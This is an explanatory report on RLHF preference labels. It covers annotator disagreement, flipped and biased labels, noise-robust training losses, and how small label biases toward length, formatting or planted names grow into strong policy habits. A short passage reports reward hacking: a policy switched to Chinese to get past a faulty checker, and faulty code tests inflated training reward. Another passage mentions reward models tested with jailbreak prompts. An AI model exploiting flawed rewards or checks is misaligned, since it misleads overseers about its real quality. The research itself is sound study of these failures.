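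| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although most people prefer the brief one. That may be a good compromise, but if the long answer weren't in the dataset, the brief one would score highest. A developer's decision to include or leave out one answer can therefore change which of the others the reward model ranks first.

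Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would drop to 40%, and their favourite would win.

A vote also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that when the assistant mentions the grant, 80% of users lose one unit of benefit and the other 20% gain twenty. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it favoured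 people with extreme views.

They tested a real case of hidden context, the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did so for 4%. A model trained on both, with no indication of whether each annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness, did so for 25%.

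Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate datasets, but only 53% on the combined data. The drop suggests that something outside the text was affecting the labels. Another version cut the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness than an ordinary reward model.

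### Using several labels for one comparison

Suppose four annotators judge a pair, and three prefer answer A. The developer has at least five ways to use their votes.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A win for A, the same as if all four had agreed |
| Soft label | A target of 0.75 |
| Dropping divided comparisons | Nothing |
| Modelling each annotator | Four labels, each linked to a person |
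| Predicting a distribution | The votes, as evidence of both the average score and its spread |

Majority voting is the usual way to settle disagreements, and it teaches the model to clearly prefer one answer even when people are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, its scores for the two answers were 1.57 points apart when annotators had agreed and 1.22 when they had not.

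Training on all four votes separately has the same effect as a soft label of 0.75. In the same study, this made a Bradley–Terry model less confident overall, even on pairs where annotators agreed. For those pairs in MultiPref, its average probability for the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%. The researchers then trained models that predict distributions of scores, and these models were better than standard reward models at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

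In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared majority votes with soft labels on four datasets and found neither consistently more accurate. On the original RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 75.9% with majority votes and 71.7% with soft labels, but the same size of model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 77.7% with majority votes and 79.4% with soft labels. The difference was clearer when the researchers trained policies against the MultiPref reward models and used a larger reward model, in place of human judges, to score the results. Quality soon dropped under the majority-vote model, but they report no such rapid decline for soft labels.

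A soft label of 0.5 can mean that everyone found the two answers about equal or that half the people strongly preferred each one. Predicting a distribution of scores for each answer could separate these cases, but comparisons alone don't fix the scale, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and scores follow a bell curve. If 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 16% the high one, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

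With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose to between 78% and 82% for MultiPref. But the labels came from a strong external reward model or from language-model judges, so part of the gain may come from those models' guidance rather than from better treatment of disagreement.

Ali and colleagues report a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. With DPO, models trained on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on majority votes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples (5,475 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs).

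NVIDIA left examples on which annotators strongly disagreed out of the original HelpSteer2 release, but Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their own data generally made reward models less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

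Modelling each annotator keeps the most information but needs enough choices from each person. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas. The method then estimates how much each dimension matters to a person, describes the estimates in words and lets the person correct them. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, the dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further. The method looks less promising for chatbot answers, where the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% in the other domains.

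### More labels or more comparisons?

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could collect one label for each of 3,000 comparisons or three for each of 1,000. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

This result also helps us tell whether annotators make occasional slips or often have no preference, which we can't tell from two labels. If everyone shares a view of the better answer but sometimes slips, 72% agreement means that each person picks it about 83% of the time. A majority of three would pick it 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If people instead had firm, shared views on 44% of pairs and flipped a coin for the rest, the majority would still agree with a researcher only 72% of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to the 78% expected from occasional slips, at least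 for summaries judged under detailed instructions.

Even so, the researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. This is reasonable because a general preference, such as one for accurate summaries, appears in thousands of pairs, and occasional slips average out across them. New pairs also show the model more varied answers. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, or when the answers are costly to produce. They are also the only way to find out which pairs people disagree on. Stiennon and colleagues compromised by drawing 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool.

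*ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, tries to get more from each comparison by inferring how strong the preference was. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, but some are faster than others in general. The method therefore sorts comparisons into groups, for instance by annotator, and uses only the order of response times within each group. For two comparisons, it trains the reward model to make this quantity as large as possible:

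exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Here s₁ is the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the faster comparison, and s₂ is the gap in the slower one. Making s₁ larger than s₂ raises the first factor, and the 1s push both gaps above zero. If a group has only one comparison, the expression becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training. Real response times from MultiPref didn't help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent rating and justifying their choices. Using the preference strengths that annotators reported raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

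Agreement among MultiPref's four annotators worked better. It added 3 points on RewardBench 2 and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But labelling 7,000 comparisons four times takes 28,000 labels, which could have covered 28,000 different comparisons once. Low agreement also doesn't always mean that preferences are weak. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of those in HelpSteer2, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and this approach would treat those preferences as weak.

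### Whose judgment is the annotator giving?

Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that developers can't say whether a minority label is wrong until they decide what annotators are for. For example, if a model quotes an offensive word from a popular song and three of four annotators object, the majority alone doesn't show that the fourth is wrong.

On what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. If the developer would have objected, as the other three annotators did, the lone dissenter is wrong; otherwise, the three are wrong. OpenAI took roughly this approach with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough cut-off when choosing contractors.

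Under the evidence model, annotators help the developer find something out. If the question is whether a medical dose is correct, a lone dissenter is probably mistaken, unless they know more than the others. But if the developer wants to know what the community finds offensive, the dissent is part of the answer. When one of four annotators isn't offended, the best estimate from that small sample is that a quarter of people don't mind. A soft label keeps this information, which a majority vote would discard.

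On the authority model, annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves. Being outvoted doesn't make a dissenter's label a mistake. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator and lets the developer choose whose votes count and in what proportions.

So agreement is a sensible quality check only under the extension model or when annotators are reporting facts. A developer who removes dissenters and then says the data represents public opinion has combined two incompatible aims. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. When annotators are told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy while another follows their own conscience.

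Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for different kinds of question. The developer could decide matters of style, so a company that wanted brief answers could treat votes for long ones as errors, even though those votes accurately record what some people like. Knowledgeable annotators would check facts, a cross-section of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative group would decide how the model handles political controversy. This would cost more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict. The authority model is also the hardest to put into practice, because it requires a random or representative group of annotators and a company that has agreed to follow their decisions.

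## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Random mistakes do fairly little harm if they affect well under half of the labels and the developer has plenty of comparisons. They weaken the evidence for a preference without reversing it. The damage grows quickly as the error rate approaches 50%. A reward model's accuracy can understate the harm to the policy. Several training methods correct for random mistakes, but they can reinforce a mistake that most annotators share.

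### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B after careful reading, but annotators click the wrong button 20% of the time. A vote for A can come from someone who prefers A and clicks correctly, or from someone who prefers B and clicks wrongly. If p is the true share who prefer A and ε is the flip rate, then

recorded share for A = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

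If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a fraction ε = 0.2 of the labels is flipped at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2, or 68%, of the labeled comparisons. Random flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so a lead of 30 percentage points becomes 18. The better answer still wins most comparisons as long as ε is below one half.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation in a vote shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead 0.6 times as large needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. The general rule is 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is most accurate for close calls:

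| Flip rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to none flipped | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

The extra labels don't have to be for the same pair, because a model combines evidence from similar comparisons. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for DPO, IPO and similar methods. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferred answers and that training is brief. As the dataset grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half at a pace that matches the rule above apart from a logarithmic factor, though loosely clustered data needs many more comparisons.

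Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between scores. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, an 80% preference shows up as 68%, and the reward model fits it with a gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39. Even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the time, so its gap should be 1.39 however good it is. With the same KL penalty, the policy then moves less towards the better answers.

### Flipping labels on purpose

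In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons. They used four public datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Those trained on UltraFeedback and on votes from LMArena held up best.

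Those percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means scoring 63%, which loses about a third of the improvement over guessing. Keeping 79% means scoring 55%.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' accuracy fell and their predicted probabilities gathered around 50%, as the formula implies. Calibration improved, however, probably because the original models had been overconfident. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%.

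A wrong label can also be a milder error than a reversal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer2, where annotators rate the difference between two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The researchers corrupted the labels and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict these levels. In some runs they moved labels one level up or down with equal odds, and in others they replaced labels with a random level.

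| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench score, moved one level | RewardBench score, random level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level had no clear effect. That isn't surprising, since "slightly better" can become a tie but never "slightly worse". Replacing a label with a random level is more damaging, though the preference is still in the right direction nearly half the time. Replacing 50% of the labels this way reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. The scores in the middle column vary by almost 4 points with no clear trend, so the first drop in the right-hand column could be chance.

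The one-level shifts go up as often as down and cancel out over many comparisons, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them "systematic". The experiment didn't test consistent errors, such as an annotator always rating longer answers one level too high.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Held-out comparisons contain wrong labels too, so the flip formula also applies to held-out accuracy. If 20% of test labels are wrong, a reward model that picks the truly better answer 90% of the time scores 74% and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 68%, so the measured difference is 6 points instead of 10.

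Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their seven-level reward model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. The ordinary model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.83 points, while theirs ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.50. A policy can gain much more reward by exploiting a large mistake than a small one. But their method also penalises large values for the cut-off points between levels, which can shrink all the scores, so some of the drop in average size may only be a change of scale.

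Finally, a test set contains a fixed list of pairs, whereas a policy searches for whatever scores highest. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the results of this search. A language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and GPT-5 compared that answer with the language model's default answer. GPT-5 also compared answers from policies trained with DPO with those from the starting model. The table shows how often the reward model's pick or the trained policy's answer won.

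| What they tested | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20, Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Best of 20, Qwen 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| DPO, Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama 3B, Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the smaller reward model picked answers that were worse than the default. These flips came on top of any errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave 44% wrong.

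An earlier experiment controlled the error rate more closely. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They used it to generate labels with a chosen share of errors, then trained a 770-million-parameter policy on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the policy was still better than before DPO, but purely random labels made it worse.

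Later papers often repeat the 30-point figure without the caveat that it applies only at very high error rates. The curve steepens as the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule predicts. Under that rule, raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples the number.

Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given error rate, flipping every pair's label with equal probability did about as much harm as concentrating the errors on close calls. But the errors were independent of each other in every version they tested. A stronger KL penalty didn't help, and sometimes made the policy worse.

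### How many labels are wrong?

Researchers often say that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant training method, gives this range. Wang and colleagues attribute it to Gao and colleagues, who collected figures from earlier work. In those figures, any label that differs from a reference label counts as noise. For example, crowdworkers disagreed with the reference labels on 19–37% of comparisons in one dataset.

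But a disagreement rate is not an error rate. Two people who each make independent mistakes on 16% of pairs disagree on about 27%, and some disagreements are a matter of taste rather than mistakes.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. The estimates range from 1% to 48%.

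| Dataset | What the original labels record | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, from 0 to 3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, from 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, from 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two answers is better | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Which of two Reddit replies is better | 47.8% |

The low figures come from datasets that rate each answer separately and the high ones from datasets that only compare answers, which may explain much of the difference. The method scores one answer at a time, and there are about twice as many HH-RLHF examples as comparisons, so the researchers appear to have labelled each answer separately as preferred or rejected. But the rejected answer to one prompt can be better than the preferred answer to another. A model given only one answer would often predict its label wrongly,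 and Cleanlab could then flag a correct label.

The high estimates also conflict with how well other models predict the same labels. If 48% of the SHP labels had been flipped at random, no model could agree with more than about 52% of them. Yet in the figures Gao and colleagues collected, a reward model agreed with about 74%. A 39% flip rate in HH-RLHF would limit agreement to 61%, but language-model judges agreed with 70–72% of those labels.

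This argument rules out only random flips. A model can learn to predict errors that follow a pattern, such as choosing the longer answer regardless of quality. Cleanlab can miss these errors because its predictions come from a model trained on the data. A low error estimate therefore shows that the labels are predictable, but they could still be wrong.

### Building the flip rate into training

Label smoothing is the simplest correction. It gives every preferred answer a soft label of 1 − ε instead of 1, so repeated training on a single label no longer widens the gap between the two answers' scores forever. But on average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping another ε of the labels at random, and it doesn't undo the existing flips. If 20% of the labels are already wrong and the developer sets ε to 0.2, the predicted probability that people prefer an answer settles at 68%, even when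 everyone prefers it.

Robust DPO tries to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, where L is the ordinary DPO loss:

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.2, each comparison contributes 1.33 times the loss for its recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. If A is the better answer, 80% of the labels favour A and 20% favour B. Across all the comparisons, the loss for A gets a total weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The loss for B gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so the wrong labels cancel out.

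The cancellation needs many labels, though, and most comparisons have only one. For a single label, the robust loss has no lower limit. Ordinary DPO's gradient with respect to the gap shrinks toward zero as the gap widens, but with ε at 0.2, robust DPO's gradient never falls below a third of ordinary DPO's maximum, so the developer has to limit training in some other way. The weights also grow as the assumed flip rate rises, reaching 5.5 and −4.5 when ε is 0.45.

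Wang and colleagues instead include the chance of a flip in the model's prediction:

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × (1 − σ(gap))

The new loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, apart from a constant. Labels to which the model assigns a very low probability have little effect on training. If the recorded winner scores 5 points below the loser, the gradient on the score gap is 99% of its maximum in ordinary training, but about 2% of that maximum under the new loss with ε at 0.2.

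The comparison used HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, and UltraFeedback with no added flips. The table shows win rates against the starting model and includes Dr.DPO, another loss designed for noisy labels.

| Method | HH-RLHF and summaries, Llama 3B | HH-RLHF and summaries, Qwen 1.7B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
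| Label smoothing | 70.7% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% | 58.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 85.3% | 76.6% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| Unbiased DPO (Wang and colleagues) | 85.9% | 79.4% | 74.3% | 60.6% |

The unbiased method has the highest average in every column, but IPO gets much of the same gain without assuming anything about wrong labels. Ordinary DPO also lags well behind on the summaries even with no added flips. Part of the improvement probably comes from preventing overconfidence in general.

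The evidence for robust DPO is mixed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) found that it produced better policies than DPO or label smoothing, including with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But when Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on comparisons built from UltraFeedback prompts, robust DPO won 37% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and ordinary DPO won 41%. (These and the other AlpacaEval 2 figures below correct for answer length.)

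### Choosing or learning the flip rate

All three corrections need a value for ε, which developers rarely know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5–20% covers most real data. A developer who trusted the common claim of 20–40% would choose a much higher value. Developers can try several values and keep the one that gives the best policy, but they need reliable test judgments to do so.

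Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε is harmless with their loss, but the proof assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better and is labelled as preferred whenever the label is correct. Suppose people split 70–30 between two answers and no one has made a mistake. With ε set to 0.2, the best-fitting prediction is 83–17. At 0.3 or above, the loss pushes the prediction towards certainty, so the method treats the disagreement as error and removes it.

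RE-PO estimates the reliability of each annotator during training. It starts by assuming that a label is correct with probability η, set to 0.9 in the main experiments, and then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Use the current policy to calculate p, the probability that the recorded winner is the better answer.
2. Combine p with the annotator's reliability to get the probability w that the label is correct:

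   w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

3. Train the policy with w as a soft label.
4. Move the annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

With η at 0.9, a label to which the policy assigns a 30% probability still gets a w of 0.79. At a 5% probability, w drops to 0.32 and training favours the opposite answer. Like iterative data smoothing, RE-PO uses the model's own predictions to revise its training labels. When all labels share one reliability, RE-PO maximises the same probability as the unbiased loss, but it learns the flip rate.

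On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5%, and that of a Llama 3 model from 40.8% to 44.1%. The training datasets don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work. On MultiPref, where they could estimate the reliability of each of 227 annotators, the gains were 3 and 4.4 points.

The largest gain, 7 points for the Mistral model, depends on starting η at 0.9. When the researchers started it at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the model scored about 31% and the gain fell to between 2 and 3 points. They report that 0.9 performed best on the same benchmark, so the 7-point gain may be somewhat optimistic.

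Cao and colleagues also prove that RE-PO recovers each annotator's true reliability if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences, though such a policy would have little left to learn. They acknowledge that if a model starts out badly wrong, the method may treat wrong labels as correct. But in a test with simulated errors, the estimates closely followed the true error rates. Annotators with unusual tastes often disagree with the policy, so RE-PO may rate them as unreliable.

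### Leaving out suspect labels

A developer can also drop labels that look wrong. Gao and colleagues kept only comparisons with a clear difference in quality. This filtering improved the policy when the errors were concentrated in close comparisons, even though it removed over half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because those errors were just as common in the clear comparisons. The researchers identified the close comparisons using the true scores, which a developer wouldn't have, so their gains may be hard to match.

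Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar answers. It uses optimal transport, which matches the items in two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One set contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the answers with the reward model's predictions. The difference between two items is larger if the answers differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves out the matches with the largest differences and trains on the rest. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, SelectiveRM matches only 80% of the data.

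To test SelectiveRM, the researchers converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into high and low labels and flipped 20% of those used for training. SelectiveRM's average squared error was 11–36% lower than with ordinary training. The best rival method achieved most of this reduction, cutting the error by 10–30%.

The policies improved less. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model scored 72.7% for safety on a set of adversarial prompts when trained with the ordinary reward model, and 74.5% when trained with SelectiveRM. SelectiveRM also raised the scores on two other safety tests, from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4%.

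Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM for data in which some answers are harder to label than others, but the main test gave every label the same chance of flipping. The method also depends on similar answers deserving similar labels, so it can discard a correct label when an answer differs from similar answers in one important detail, such as a wrong date.

### When annotators make the same mistake

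If people are evenly split between two answers, random flips leave the recorded share at 50%, because 0.5 × (1 − 2ε) + ε = 0.5 for any flip rate ε. An error that annotators share can make an even split look like a preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers temporary conditions that shift people's choices in the same direction. For example, if fatigue affects 30% of the labels and makes annotators 10 percentage points more likely to choose the simpler answer, an even split becomes 53–47.

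That shift would be hard to notice in any single pair. But if it recurs throughout the dataset, a reward model learns to score simpler answers 0.12 higher. Under the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, a policy that initially wrote both kinds equally often would end up writing the simpler kind 77% of the time.

A shared error has this effect only if the policy can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training on tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. In one case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. In another, faulty tests for code inflated the reward during training but didn't change accuracy on new problems. The review concludes that errors the policy can't exploit behave much like random noise.

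Corrections for random flips can make a shared error worse. Suppose people are evenly split between a long answer and a short one. Annotators who prefer the long answer misclick 10% of the time, but those who prefer the short one choose the long answer by mistake 30% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The long answer then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the labels. A developer who knows that the average error rate is 20% and corrects for it would calculate

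(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 67%

The true figure is 50%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. Robust DPO and the unbiased loss both do this when they have enough labels, because they assume mistakes are equally likely in either direction.

Methods that look for suspicious labels can miss common errors, because a common error doesn't look suspicious. If most annotators favour long answers, the policy in RE-PO learns to predict that choice and gives less weight to the careful annotator who disagrees. SelectiveRM keeps the biased labels because they match those of similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a real pattern in the data.

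A developer could correct the example above by using separate error rates of 10% and 30%. But they couldn't learn those rates from the recorded choices alone, because a real 60–40 preference for long answers would produce the same labels. They would also need judgments from people who don't share the habit, or pairs where the better answer is already known.

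## How do quirks in the labels reach the trained model's behaviour?

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the policy, because the reward model turns the preference into a difference in scores and policy training magnifies that difference. Researchers have confirmed this by planting biases in the labels and checking what the trained models did. Habits that nobody planted, such as long answers, bullet points and the word "delve", are harder to trace. Most studies of them test only one step, and pretraining or supervised fine-tuning could explain some of the results.

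### From one annotator in ten to most of the answers

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. One annotator in ten always picks the longer answer, and the others choose at random. The longer answer then wins

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits this with a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add to one. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.20 in favour of long answers multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 7.4. If the starting model wrote long answers 20% of the time, that share rises to 65%. With β at 0.05, it rises to 93%.

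The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. With β at 0.1, moving from 20% to 65% long answers raises the average score by 0.09 but incurs a penalty of only 0.05. The table shows the final share of long answers for other preferences and other values of β, again starting from 20%.

| Labels favouring the longer answer | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 27% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
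| 60% | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the reward model learns the bonus for length exactly and applies it to every prompt, and that policy training reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, which would make the effect smaller. An overconfident reward model would make it larger, because its gap would be wider than 0.20. The final share of long answers is the same even if the answers differ in quality, as long as quality simply adds to the score and varies as much among long answers as among short ones.

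Reusing a reward model can multiply the odds of a long answer again. If a developer starts each new model from the policy just trained and uses the same reward model, with β at 0.1, the share of long answers rises from 20% to 65% in the first round, 93% in the second and 99% in the third. Each round penalises only movement away from the previous policy, so nothing pulls the model back towards the original 20%.

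Some developers skip policy training and have the reward model pick the best of several answers. If the candidates are equally good, any bonus for length makes the reward model pick a long answer whenever there is one. With eight candidates from the same starting model, it picks a long answer 83% of the time.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) derives the same multiplication for DPO. It also proves that you can't tell from the labels alone whether a preference shared by every annotator is a bias or reflects a real difference in quality.

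### Planting a bias on purpose

To test the whole process, Ferrara and colleagues added a signature to each answer in UltraFeedback. The first names came from earlier discrimination studies, which had associated them with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then judged the pairs of answers, with four annotators judging each pair. On average, they favoured women's names enough to choose them about 73% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. The starting models used each group of names about equally often.

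After DPO, a 500-million-parameter policy gave women's names a probability of 96%, and an 8-billion-parameter policy gave them 97%. Names associated with Black people reached about 99% in both, even though a third of the annotators tended to prefer other names and these names won only 67% of the comparisons between otherwise identical answers. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can't explain the shift, because the researchers had balanced the starting models and generated the labels themselves. But a signature is unusually easy to change because the rest of the answer can stay the same.

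Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that very few labels can bias a reward model. They removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback. Then they added pairs of answers that differed only in that the preferred one had the formatting. They tested the reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, which also differed only in formatting.

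| Formatted pairs added, as a share of the data | Lists win | Bold text wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, had such a large effect on lists partly because the researchers had removed every other example with a list. All the comparisons that could teach the reward model about lists therefore favoured them. In an ordinary dataset, conflicting labels would limit the gap, as the nine random annotators do in the example above, so the experiment doesn't show that a 1% share of biased annotators is enough to distort a reward model.

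The planted bias reached the policies too. Zhang and colleagues trained some with reinforcement learning, some with DPO on one large batch of answers, and some with DPO in three rounds, with new answers generated for each round. The policy trained in rounds used bold text and lists about as often after 20,000 prompts as the single-batch policy did after 60,000, and its use of them kept increasing after that. This looks like the compounding described above, because each round started from the previous policy. But the later rounds also trained on fresher answers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

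A developer who removes a habit from the preference comparisons may still get it from the starting model. In one experiment, a reward model trained on comparisons without formatted examples still scored bold text slightly higher, and a policy trained against it used more bold text and lists than before. Both models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences and which often used these formats.

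### Long answers

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and synthetic labels for conversations (RLCD).

To separate the effect of length from other effects, one study grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. Any improvement that disappeared within the ranges came from writing longer answers.

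| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of score improvement due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers about as slightly as the labels in the one-in-ten example, yet length accounted for an estimated 98% of the improvement. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 85%.

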